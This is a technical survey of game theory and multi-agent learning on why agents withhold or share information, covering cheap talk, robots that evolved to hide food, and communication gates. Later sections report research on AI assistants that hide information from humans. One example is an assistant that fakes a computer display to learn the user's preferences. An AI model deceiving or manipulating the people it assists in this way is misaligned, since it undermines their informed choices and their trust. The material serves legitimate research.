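| Bias b | Messages | Boundaries | Listener's average loss | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
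| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0 |

The speaker's average loss is always the listener's loss plus b². Both agents therefore prefer the more informative equilibria, however large the bias.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that even small differences between an agent's goals and its team's can motivate a well-informed agent to hoard information. In this example, however, a speaker with a small bias (b = 0.01) still conveys 96% of the useful information. So if a speaker is almost silent when interests differ only slightly, an engineer should suspect another cause, although a small bias may do more harm with other payoffs.

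Real agents often observe a limited set of values, which makes honesty easier. If x can take K evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the smallest possible lie moves the listener's action by 1/(K − 1), and lying benefits the speaker only if that step is less than 2b. Honest reports can therefore last as long as b is at most 1/(2(K − 1)), which is 0.025 for 21 values. For a speaker that sees only 0 or 1, the limit is 0.5, twice the bias at which a speaker that observes a continuous value falls silent.

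Bias can also differ from one fact to another. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns 1 if the buyer takes either good and 0 otherwise. Because the seller always wants a sale, the buyer would learn nothing from its praise for a single good. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. If the goods' values and the buyer's alternative are all independent and uniform between 0 and 1, reporting the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both parties gain. The check for misreports is therefore worth running separately on each kind of private information.

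### What learners do in the same game

The formula gives the most that an equilibrium can convey, but at every bias there are also equilibria with each smaller number of messages, down to babbling. Sobel and Crawford argued informally for the most informative one. Wolitzky reports a later argument for it by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which considers a speaker that has seen the lowest value, x = 0. With b = 0.1, this speaker wants 0.1 but gets 0.5 under babbling, so it would gain by proving that x is 0. With two messages it gets 0.15 and would not gain by proving it. An equilibrium in which the lowest speaker would gain from proof is less plausible, because a speaker known to exaggerate upwards should be believable when it admits to a low value.

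Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether training finds these equilibria by having two simple reinforcement learners play the game for up to ten million rounds. Each kept a table of estimated payoffs, and random exploration declined towards zero. The pairs settled into equilibrium play, and their messages were less informative when the bias was larger. At intermediate biases, the messages conveyed as much information as in the best equilibrium, or as in the second best where the speaker was nearly indifferent between the two. Condorelli and Furlan note that human subjects typically reveal more than even the best equilibrium allows.

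Calvano and colleagues got a different result with a speaker that learns and a listener that always gives the best response to the speaker's current policy. They proved that no equilibrium is stable when the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the code kept changing. In low states, the speaker adopted the message for a slightly higher state, and in that higher state it switched to another. The old message for the low states became so rare that the listener treated it as uninformative and chose an action near the middle, which made the message attractive to the speaker in middle states. Even so, both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium.

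The difference may come from the listener or from exploration. Calvano and colleagues kept a small amount of random messaging throughout, which they blame for the failure to settle. Their result also means that the formula isn't an upper limit for agents that are still learning. A changing code can look like noise when one pools messages from a long stretch of training, so mutual information is best estimated over a short window or with the policies frozen.

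Reducing exploration very slowly nearly always led to full disclosure when interests coincided, but it left the speaker worse off when there was a bias.

Despite their disagreement, both studies found substantial communication at moderate biases. Conflict of interest would therefore be a poor explanation for complete silence from a speaker with a bias of 0.1 in this game. That inference rests on small tables of payoffs, though, and may not hold for neural networks, which most learned agents are.

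### A conflict measured in degrees

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks in a game that can be set anywhere from full cooperation to full competition. The speaker sees its own target, a random point on a circle. The listener's target lies b degrees further round, but the listener doesn't see it. The speaker sends one symbol, the listener chooses a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

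If the listener learns nothing, its choice is on average 90 degrees from either target, so 90 is the no-communication baseline for each agent. How much the speaker gains by informing the listener depends on what the listener then does:

| Bias | Each agent's loss if the listener aims halfway | Speaker's loss if the listener hits its own target | Each agent's loss under silence |
|---|---|---|---|
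| 30° | 15° | 30° | 90° |
| 90° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| 120° | 60° | 120° | 90° |
| 150° | 75° | 150° | 90° |
| 180° | 90° | 180° | 90° |

When the bias is 180 degrees, the two agents' losses always add up to 180, so one can gain only at the other's expense. At any smaller bias, both would gain if the listener aimed halfway between their targets. But the listener's reward favours aiming at its own target, and if it does so when the bias exceeds 90 degrees, the speaker does worse than under silence.

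Noukhovitch and colleagues tested biases from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. At each bias they tried 100 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and vocabulary size, and averaged the results over five random seeds. In the best runs, the total loss rose with the bias but stayed below the baseline at lower levels of conflict. From 120 degrees, information transfer was erratic and negligible. The search over settings makes it less likely that a poor choice of learning rate caused this failure. Communication broke down roughly where full disclosure begins to hurt the speaker, though with steps of 30 degrees, the limit for these agents could lie anywhere between 90 and 120.

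These policies also kept changing, much like the cycling code of Calvano and colleagues, though the losses stayed fairly steady. Even at zero bias, the agents communicated imperfectly, which Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute to the limited set of symbols and unstable training. The same causes can therefore contribute to a shortfall at high bias, and a run with zero bias helps show how much.

The experiment responded to earlier claims that agents fail to communicate when they don't share a reward. It also casts doubt on some earlier evidence that such agents do communicate. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that the competitive predators in Singh and colleagues' study were really playing a cooperative game while they were searching.

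### Information that the speaker would be better off keeping

When Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with a continuous number, the total loss was lower, even at high biases, which made communication seem better. But in the best runs at 120 and 150 degrees, the listener came close to its own target while the speaker's loss was close to the full bias, well above the 90 degrees it would have lost under silence.

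The paper calls an information transfer "communication" only when both agents do better than they would without it. When only one gains, whether speaker or listener, the paper calls it "manipulation". Biologists have used "manipulation" for animals that exploit those receiving their signals, but here the listener was reading information that the speaker would have been better off hiding.

The usual measures can't detect manipulation. With a bias of 120 degrees, the speaker loses 120 and the listener 0 if the listener hits its own target, and each loses 60 if the listener aims halfway. The total loss is 120 in both cases. Causal influence can't distinguish them either, because the listener depends on the message in both. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the sum of squared losses, which is 14,400 for the uneven outcome and 7,200 for the even one. They still recommend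 checking each agent against its own baseline, since the best run by that measure may also involve manipulation.

A speaker that reveals information to its own detriment may be badly trained. In these experiments, the speaker's network produced the mean and variance of the distribution its message was drawn from. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the network produce the logarithm of the variance instead, manipulation became much rarer. At 120 and 150 degrees, the agents also divided the losses more fairly and performed much better overall. Since the payoffs were the same, the 120-degree limit must depend partly on how the agents send and learn messages. Silence at that bias therefore doesn't prove that the conflict of interest made communication impossible.

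The comparison with a closed channel also shows the opposite case, in which the speaker gains from silence. Noukhovitch and colleagues found an example in Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, where an agent that did better without communication learned to hide its offers.

### Robots that learned to hide their food

The clearest history of concealment comes from evolved robots. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated 100 groups of 10 robots for 500 generations and repeated this 20 times. Each group searched a square arena three metres across containing food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc beneath each. A robot gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost one for each unit at the poison.

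The robots could also emit blue light, which others could see from a distance, without any penalty to their own scores. The best-scoring 20% of robots became the parents of the next generation. Because selection acted on individual scores and regrouped the robots at random, a robot's genes were no more likely to be passed on when its companions did well. There was room for only eight robots at the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away. Sharing could therefore raise the group's payoff while lowering that of the robot that shared.

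At first the robots flashed at random, but as they became better at finding food and staying there, more of the blue light came from around it, which revealed where the food was. Mitri and colleagues measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score kept rising when the lights had to stay random, but when the robots' use of light could evolve, it peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and fell sharply over the next 30 generations. From about generation 50, these robots were less likely to emit light at the food than anywhere else in the arena.

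Yet the blue light never stopped carrying some information about food. Mitri and colleagues argue that the pressure to hide food weakens as robots succeed in hiding it. When blue light predicts food well, a robot that lights up at the food soon attracts others. Once the light predicts little, other robots respond to it less, so lighting up does the robot little harm.

The two-state game shows the same effect if the speaker is rewarded when the listener is wrong. The speaker's reward is then ½ − 2ed, where e measures how closely the speaker follows a code and d how closely the listener does. If d is 0.4, reducing e from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the reward by 0.08. If d has fallen to 0.05, the same change raises it by only 0.01, which training noise can easily outweigh.

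The robots' behaviour supports this account, though not strongly. Their attraction to blue light rose until generation 36 and then declined until about generation 200. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when the attraction was stronger, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 repetitions.

Random mutation also helped maintain some signalling. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, the robots at the food emitted light 8% of the time instead of 12%. The amount of information didn't fall, however, because the robots had also become better at reaching the food, so more of them were there to reveal its location.

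In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up at the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. An engineer who tested a robot from the second group might conclude that it was cooperative, even though its population had evolved under steady pressure to conceal the food. A weak signal that survives training is therefore poor evidence that sharing information benefits the speaker.

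An agent with a reason to hide something may also have to change how it moves. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent on its own to reach a goal that an observer would later have to guess. They added β · I to its reward, where I was the mutual information between its goal and its actions, or between its goal and the places it visited. A positive β rewarded the agent for revealing its goal, and a second agent that later watched it earned more. A negative β rewarded the agent for hiding its goal, and the second agent earned less.

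### Gains that neither agent can secure

A speaker with bias b loses b² on average under full disclosure and b² + 1/12 under silence. Full disclosure therefore reduces the speaker's average loss by 1/12 at any bias, and it reduces the listener's by the same amount. Yet cheap talk conveys nothing once b reaches 0.25. The speaker would benefit from committing to honesty before seeing x, but after seeing x it has an incentive to exaggerate.

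A promise by the listener could work as well. Suppose that at b = 0.25 the listener bound itself to take whatever action the speaker recommended. The speaker would recommend x + 0.25 and lose nothing, instead of losing 0.146 on average under silence. The listener would lose 0.0625 instead of 0.083. Both would gain, but a listener free to change its mind would subtract 0.25 from each recommendation, and the speaker would go back to exaggerating. As Wolitzky explains, the theory of cheap talk assumes that neither side can commit itself in this way, and allowing either side to do so makes more outcomes possible. (Repeated play and enforceable commitments can sometimes supply the missing promise.)

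Exploitation is the more direct danger in the circular game. At a bias of 120 degrees, each agent would lose 60 if the speaker were honest and the listener aimed halfway between their targets, compared with 90 under silence. But like the speaker at risk in the earlier payoff table, this speaker benefits from sharing only if the listener is fair often enough. The listener would have to aim halfway more than 50% of the time at 120 degrees, and more than 80% of the time at 150, even though it is rewarded for aiming at its own target.

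An experimenter can test whether the risk of exploitation explains a speaker's silence by removing the chance to exploit. The experimenter makes messages truthful by construction, fixes the listener's policy at the halfway rule, and retrains the speaker, leaving it free to transmit or stay silent. If the speaker now transmits much more often, its earlier silence probably depended on what the listener did with the information. Both restrictions are necessary. If the speaker could lie to a listener bound to aim halfway, it would exploit the listener by reporting a target 60 degrees from its real one, which would bring the listener to the speaker's own target.

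### When silence should collapse

Cheap talk is a demanding case because the speaker can say anything. On some other channels, an agent can withhold its observation but not falsify it, as when a sensor signs its readings cryptographically. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with models of such verifiable information, which go back to separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Their unravelling argument implies that silence should be hard to sustain when information is verifiable.

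Suppose x is again uniform between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate of x to be as high as possible. If every speaker is silent, the listener estimates 0.5, so a speaker that has seen a value above 0.5 gains by showing it. Silence now means that x is below 0.5, and the listener's estimate after silence falls to 0.25. Speakers that have seen values above 0.25 then gain by showing them, which lowers the estimate after silence to 0.125, and so on. In the end only the lowest value remains hidden, and the listener can infer it from the silence.

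The argument also works for the speaker with b = 0.25, which can't convey anything by cheap talk. When silence leads the listener to choose 0.5, this speaker does better by disclosing any x above 0.5. The listener then lowers its choice after silence to 0.25, so the speaker does better by disclosing any x above 0.25, and the process repeats for lower values. Bias alone therefore can't explain why such a speaker stays silent on a verifiable channel.

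Unravelling can fail for several reasons, however. The listener may not know whether the speaker has anything to disclose. Suppose that with probability q the speaker has seen nothing and can't prove it. Silence is then partly innocent, and a speaker with a low x can hide among the uninformed. If speakers that want a high estimate keep quiet below a threshold s, the listener's estimate after silence must equal s:

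s = [ q · ½ + (1 − q) · s · s/2 ] / [ q + (1 − q) · s ],

which gives s = √q / (1 + √q). If the speaker is uninformed a quarter of the time, it hides the lowest third of values when it does have information. Even if it is uninformed only 1% of the time, it can hide about the lowest 9%.

A penalty for disclosure has a similar effect. If showing x reduces the speaker's payoff by c, only speakers with values above 2c gain by showing them, because the listener estimates a silent speaker's value as c, the midpoint of the hidden range from 0 to 2c. A penalty of 0.1 therefore keeps the lowest fifth of values hidden.

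The listener must also learn to draw conclusions from silence. A listener keeps estimating 0.5 if its policy is frozen or if it takes silence to mean that the speaker has learned nothing new. Speakers below 0.5 can then stay silent indefinitely. Calvano and colleagues discuss naive listeners of the second kind. A learned listener may behave the same way if it trained with a speaker whose messages sometimes got lost.

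A suspicious listener can bring about full disclosure only if it has a response to silence that no speaker would prefer to disclosing. On the line, it can assume the lowest value, which no speaker who wants a high estimate would prefer. On the circle, no such response exists, because any point the listener chooses after silence is some speaker's target, and that speaker does better by staying silent than by disclosing and losing b degrees. Verification would therefore not bring about full disclosure in the circular game at any bias above zero.

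The foraging robots present a more basic obstacle to unravelling, which starts with an informed speaker that gains by distinguishing itself from the silent ones. A robot at the food does best when the others mistake it for one that hasn't found any. If its blue light could only mean "food here", the robot would have even more reason to leave the light off.

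## Checking whether silence serves both parties

A speaker with exactly the same goals as its partner gains nothing by hiding information, but it may still do best to send little or nothing, because each message carries a penalty for both. In that case, forcing it to share would leave both worse off.

### When a message is worth sending

A message is worth sending only if the expected improvement in the listener's decision exceeds the cost of sending it. Suppose the speaker has seen s, and the listener would take action a₀ without the message and a₁ with it. If U is the pair's expected reward and c is the cost, the speaker should send the message when

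U(a₁, s) − U(a₀, s) > c.

For example, a delivery robot has to choose between a corridor and a detour. The corridor takes 10 seconds when it is clear and 40 when it is blocked, and the detour always takes 20. The corridor is blocked a fifth of the time, so it takes 16 seconds on average, and the robot will choose it without further information. A second robot has just passed the corridor and knows its state, but a message from it delays the delivery by 3 seconds. If the corridor is blocked, a warning saves 20 seconds, far more than the delay. If it is clear, the first robot will take it anyway, so a message would waste 3 seconds.

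A speaker that follows the rule stays silent on 80% of deliveries and cuts the average time to 12.6 seconds, compared with 16 seconds without messages and 15 seconds if it reports every time.

The improvement has to be measured carefully. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* scores a message by the listener's best expected reward with the message, minus its best expected reward without it. In the corridor example, a warning raises the listener's expected time from 16 to 20 seconds, so it scores −4. News that the corridor is clear lowers the expected time to 10 seconds and scores +6, although it doesn't change what the listener does. The scores average to the correct saving of 4 seconds, but a gate that applied them to individual messages would block the warnings and allow the good news. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous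 Agentic Teams* (2026) avoids this problem by using the sender's better-informed estimate to evaluate both the action the listener would have taken without the message and the action it takes after receiving it.

Sending a message can keep other messages from reaching the listener. *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shared channel that drops more messages when several agents transmit at once. If a lone sender loses 10% of its messages, four simultaneous senders each lose 34%. Similarly, if a listener can take in only one message per step, sending a message means losing the value of the one it displaces. A message is also worth less when several agents broadcast the same information, because the listener would lose little without it (*MUTE*, 2026).

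### Gates that learn when to open

Several recent systems train a gate to make this comparison. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, consider messages that arrive late. Their gate belongs to the listener, which requests a message only if it predicts that

G − λD > 0.

G is the estimated gain from the late message compared with no message. D measures how far the late message would shift the listener's choice from the one it would make with up-to-date information, and λ sets how much weight the delay gets. During training, the system estimates G and D using information from all the agents. After training, the listener has to predict the score from its own observation and the messages it has already received.

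Since G already compares the late message with no message, a large λ makes the gate reject messages that would have helped. A large λ may still be sensible if the estimates of G are unreliable. It matters more for diagnosis that a speaker in such a system may be silent because nobody asked. The same can happen in teams of language models. *Ask on Demand* (2026) describes a gate that approves or denies each request from one agent to another.

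Lin, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Why and Whom to Communicate?*, train a gate without fixing a price for messages. Their system records the estimated future reward at each step, along with the share of possible links in use. It groups the records by usage and discards any group that another group matches or beats on both reward and economy. It then looks for the sharpest bend in the remaining curve, and training pushes the gate towards the usage at that point. In a task where seven predators chase three prey, Lin and colleagues compared this target with simpler ones:

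| Target for the gate | Links used | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Least communication | 28% | −8.1 |
| Sharpest bend | 38% | −7.2 |
| Median point | 47% | −7.3 |
| Highest reward | 71% | −6.5 |

Raising usage from 28% to 38% adds 0.09 of reward per percentage point, but raising it from 38% to 71% adds only about 0.02 per point. Stopping at 38% is therefore right if each extra point of usage carries a penalty between 0.02 and 0.09 of reward. If messages carry no penalty, the agents lose 0.7 of reward by stopping at 38%. These slopes are rough because the standard deviations run from 0.4 to 1.0. A closed gate of this type shows that messages had diminishing returns, but not that their penalty exceeded their benefit.

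*When to Communicate* tests a simpler gate, which opens when the agents' learned estimates of the situation differ by more than a fixed threshold. On a large grid, its best setting had a 42% success rate, compared with 31% for Singh and colleagues' gate, but on a smaller grid it did slightly worse than theirs at every setting. Disagreement is only a rough guide to the value of communicating, since two agents may disagree about something that affects neither one's choice.

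### When silence carries the message

Suppose the corridor is now blocked 40% of the time. It takes 22 seconds on average, so a robot without information takes the detour. With a delay of 3 seconds per message, the pair could use any of these conventions:

| Convention | Average time |
|---|---|
| No messages | 20.0 s |
| Report every time | 17.0 s |
| Report "clear"; silence means blocked | 15.8 s |
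| Report "blocked"; silence means clear | 15.2 s |

The last convention is best because it uses a message only for the rarer event. The speaker sends nothing 60% of the time, yet the listener always knows the state of the corridor. The speaker is still communicating when it sends nothing, because silence is one of its symbols. Any calculation of mutual information should count it as one.

*Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) sets out when such an inference is sound. The listener can learn something from a missing message only if a message would have come had the facts been different. If the sender and the channel are reliable, the listener can conclude that the facts are as expected. If the sender may have crashed, the listener can conclude only that either the facts are as expected or something has failed. Redundancy can remove this doubt. If at most f senders can fail, and f + 1 senders would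 each have reported a problem, silence from all of them means there is no problem, because at least one of them must be working.

Goren and Moses used these rules to design a protocol for databases that must all agree before completing a transaction. When nothing goes wrong, the machines decide in three rounds while sending the fewest possible messages. The best earlier protocol that sent so few messages needed n + 2f rounds, where n is the number of machines and f is the number that may fail. With ten machines and three possible failures, that is 16 rounds.

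Learned agents can often tolerate some doubt about what silence means. If a tenth of the warnings get lost, the corridor is blocked in about 6% of the cases where the listener hears nothing. Taking the corridor then takes 11.9 seconds on average, still much faster than the detour. But if entering a blocked corridor took 400 seconds, the listener could rely on silence only if fewer than about 4% of warnings got lost. *Reasoning-Native Agentic Communication for 6G* (2026) proposes periodic checks so that agents can distinguish deliberate silence from an outage.

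The listener also has to know the convention. A listener that trained with another speaker may take the same silence to mean nothing, or the opposite of what the speaker meant.

### Hiding information from a partner with the same goals

So far, speaking has had a drawback for the speaker. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a helpful agent would ever reduce what its partner can see when showing more would have no drawback. Its model has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ). The reward depends on the state s, both players' actions, and a parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences and which only the human observes. After each step, each player gets its own partial observation of the state, and it chooses actions based on its history of observations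 and actions. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the human a more informative observation whatever she does. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first, by deleting details or adding noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second.

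In the main example, a human wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors. Suppose there are four versions. Versions 1, 2 and 3 are available, and versions 2 and 4 are compatible with her other software. She sees which versions are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from her list. The pair earns 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

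With the full list, she guesses among three versions and is right a third of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, 1 and 3, only version 2 is left, and she installs it. In the original example, which has ten versions, a human with the full list succeeds about 53% of the time and one with the filtered list always succeeds, if every combination with at least one working version is equally likely.

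Removing versions 1 and 3 is interference, because anybody with the full list could produce the shorter one by deleting two entries. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, including this one, every optimal pair of policies involves interference. The human needs no special code to interpret the shorter list and can choose any version on it.

### Judging the whole policy

This result seems to contradict the standard decision-theory theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing whole policies. A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the filtered list which versions will work, which the full list doesn't show. But the filtered list leaves out some available versions. Neither list can therefore be produced from the other without knowing more about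 the state, so the filtering policy doesn't count as interference.

They then prove that every game of this kind has at least one optimal pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. If a policy interferes, they replace it with a more informative one that has the same effects on the world. The human then blurs the extra information herself and acts as she did before, so the pair earns the same reward. There may be infinitely many policies, each more informative than the last, so they choose one that leaves the least uncertainty about the state, as measured by entropy.

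The filtered list gives the human less information about availability but more about compatibility, so an engineer who tested only for information about availability would wrongly conclude that the assistant was withholding information. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the pair of policies that avoids interference, or that a real partner could carry out its part.

### Three incentives to interfere

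In the CUDA example, the assistant's incentive is to convey private information. This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or has an unlimited channel for telling the human what it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that a channel would always be enough in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she must choose between two computers, and the assistant will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the CPU's brand. If both computers have CPUs, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine, so that her choice reveals whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs.

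The paper assigns a payoff of 1 to getting the right brand now and 10 to getting the right type of computer later. If all preferences are equally likely, an honest display earns 1 now and an average of 5 from the assistant's later guess, or 6 in total. The false display earns 0.5 now, because the human gets her preferred brand only half the time, and 10 later, or 10.5 in total. In principle, she could avoid the deception by choosing the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU", but few people would think to do this. Letting her state her preference removes the incentive for the false display, though asking her before every decision could become tiresome.

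The remaining incentive is to make the choice easier for a human who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. In their example, she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. After reading the summary, she therefore expects the better setting to be worth 4. With β = 1, the average rewards are:

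- Full page: ½ · 7e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · e/(e + 1) = 3.862.
- Summary: 4e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 3.928.

The full page does worse because she is careless when she knows that little is at stake, choosing the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1. The paper also suggests that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include this. The gain from using the summary is under 2% and depends on β. At β = 0.1 the full page earns 2.60 and the summary 2.39, so an assistant shouldn't assume that hiding details will help someone who makes many mistakes.

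### What hiding information costs

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information both helps and harms. Each of five products has two ratings drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one rating for each product, and the assistant sees the other rating for some of them. The assistant can hide up to four products, and the human then chooses among the rest by the ratings she sees. For a fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest ratings on its side, counting any rating it can't see as 0.5.

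The experiment had 30,000 trials for each setting, with β, which measures how reliably the human chooses, ranging from 0.01 to 100. When the assistant saw two ratings and the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01), hiding four products was best, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products reduced the reward more, because it discarded her own information. When the assistant saw no ratings, each hidden product lowered the reward. When it saw more ratings, it did better by hiding more products, up to a point.

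The average values at the extremes follow directly from the rules:

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random; assistant sees 2 ratings | Human makes no mistakes; assistant sees 0 | Same human; assistant sees 2 | Same human; assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
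| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell the human all five of its ratings and she added them to her own, the average would be 1.48. Hiding products is therefore a poor substitute for a working channel, even when it is the best the assistant can do without one.

### Signs that silence serves the team

If agents stay silent to avoid a penalty on messages, their behavior should change when the penalty changes. An experimenter can retrain the agents at several penalties, as *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) does, and score them on reward minus penalty. In the first corridor example, the speaker should send warnings at any penalty below 20 seconds and stop above it. If it sends none even when there is no penalty, the penalty doesn't explain its silence.

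Silence should also depend on how useful the information is. In *Over-communicate no more*, a 2022 study of agents in a maze, asking for directions took time. The trained agents asked mostly at junctions, where they had a real choice of moves, even when they had enough memory to ask earlier. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) reports a similar pattern in navigation agents limited to three messages. The gate controlling their messages opened mostly in the first three steps. It increased the similarity of the agents' internal states by 0.072, compared with 0.078 for constant sending and 0.020 for sending equally often at random times. This shows that the timing of the messages mattered, although similarity doesn't measure task success.

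Agents that conceal information tend to fall silent when it would be most valuable to the other party. Singh and colleagues' competing predators, for example, stopped transmitting once they had reached the prey, while a partner was still searching.

The strongest check is to compare the joint return with and without forced disclosure. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) applies a general theorem: when two players share a payoff and play optimally, giving either of them more information never lowers their expected reward. So if forced disclosure lowers the joint return, either the act of disclosing reduces it or the agents are using the information badly. To tell which, the experimenter can compare the usual forced condition, which gives the listener the observation directly, with one that makes the speaker send it through the normal channel.

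Farr and colleagues' simulations show that disclosure can do harm even when sending messages carries no penalty. Four agents searched a grid for a target, and at least two had to reach it within 200 steps. They succeeded 40.4% of the time without messages. When they broadcast their estimates at every step, they succeeded 63.9% of the time and sent 1,537 messages per search. When they broadcast only after their uncertainty had changed substantially, they succeeded 73.4% of the time with 19 messages. The listeners treated repeated messages as fresh evidence, so a confident mistake by one agent could spread to all of them. The agents followed hand-written rules, but a learned speaker might well fall silent to protect a listener like this, in which case retraining the listener would be the better remedy.

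Even if forcing the speaker to report every time lowers the joint return, selective messages may still raise it. Suppose the corridor is again blocked a fifth of the time, but each message now adds 5 seconds. The average time is 16 seconds if the speaker never reports and 17 if it always does, but only 13 if it warns the listener just when the corridor is blocked. The experimenter should therefore also run a test that forces only the messages expected to raise the joint return. If the return does rise and the two agents have a common payoff, the speaker's silence is hurting both of them, most likely because training failed.

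## Checking whether the agents have failed to learn a signal

Sometimes a speaker stays silent because training never gave the agents a code, even though both would earn more if it shared its information. In the logs this looks like concealment, since in both cases the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the training and observe how the speaker's behavior changes.

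### Why neither agent starts

The two-state game, in which the speaker sees A or B and sends X or Y, shows the difficulty in its smallest form. Two numbers between −1 and 1 describe what the agents do:

s = P(X | state A) − P(X | state B), how strongly the message depends on the state

r = P(name A | X) − P(name A | Y), how strongly the action depends on the message

The listener names A more often in state A than in state B, and the difference between the two probabilities is sr. Its success rate is therefore

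½ [1 + P(name A | state A) − P(name A | state B)] = (1 + sr)/2.

This is the earlier formula, ½ + 2ed, with s = 2e and r = 2d.

Training moves each agent in the direction that raises its reward. A small increase in s raises success by r/2 times the increase, and a small increase in r raises it by s/2 times the increase. The speaker's learning signal is therefore proportional to how much the listener already reacts, and the listener's is proportional to how much the speaker already reveals, so both learning signals are zero when s = r = 0.

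Researchers call this a joint exploration problem, because two agents must try matching behaviours at the same time before either behaviour brings a reward. Evolved robots have the same problem. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, 2020) notes that a signal without a response, or a response without a signal, is neutral or harmful, so selection easily removes it. Learning and evolution are closely related mathematically. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* points out that the standard model of how successful strategies spread through a population is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning.

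With exact values for these slopes, the agents would still move away from zero. If s and r both start at 0.01, each grows in proportion to its current size. But in the first half of the time needed to reach a perfect code, success rises only from 50.005% to 50.5%, which looks like failure on a training curve.

Real learners also have to estimate the slopes from rewards that vary by chance. If r is 0.02, the right message raises the speaker's chance of a reward by only two percentage points. The speaker would need about 5,000 trials of each message in each state for that difference to reach two standard errors, and the listener keeps changing in the meantime. If r is 0.8, a few trials are enough.

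*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues, 2019) describes two conditions that make it much harder for agents to start communicating. One is a task in which a single action is best when there are no messages. Suppose state A occurs 70% of the time and state B the rest. A listener that always names A is right 70% of the time, while one that follows random messages is right only half the time. If the speaker favours X in state A and Y in state B equally strongly, the listener gains by naming B after Y only when s, the difference between the probabilities of sending the favoured message and the other one, exceeds 0.4. Below that, the listener learns to ignore messages, so the speaker has no incentive to make them more informative.

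The other condition is an entropy bonus, which many training methods add to keep agents exploring. It rewards random choices, so it pulls both s and r back towards zero. In the two-state game with equally likely states, suppose each agent receives β times the entropy of its choices (in natural logarithms). A weak code can then grow only if β is less than half the reward for a correct answer, which is the amount a perfect code adds to the average reward. If communicating adds only 0.1, setting β to 0.1 is enough to keep both agents choosing at random.

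### What a conflict of interest changes

An invented payoff illustrates how conflict enters. Let the listener still earn (1 + sr)/2, but let the speaker earn

(1 + k · s · r)/2,

where k runs from 1, for fully shared interests, to −1, for fully opposed ones. At k = 0, the speaker earns one half whatever happens.

The speaker's learning signal is now kr/2. When the listener ignores the messages, r is zero, so the signal is zero for every k. A speaker that would love to help and one that would love to mislead then get the same feedback, and nothing in their behaviour need differ. Once the listener responds, training moves a speaker with positive k towards informing and one with negative k away from it. (The signal shrinks along with r, which is also why selection weakened among the food-hiding robots once others responded less to their lights.)

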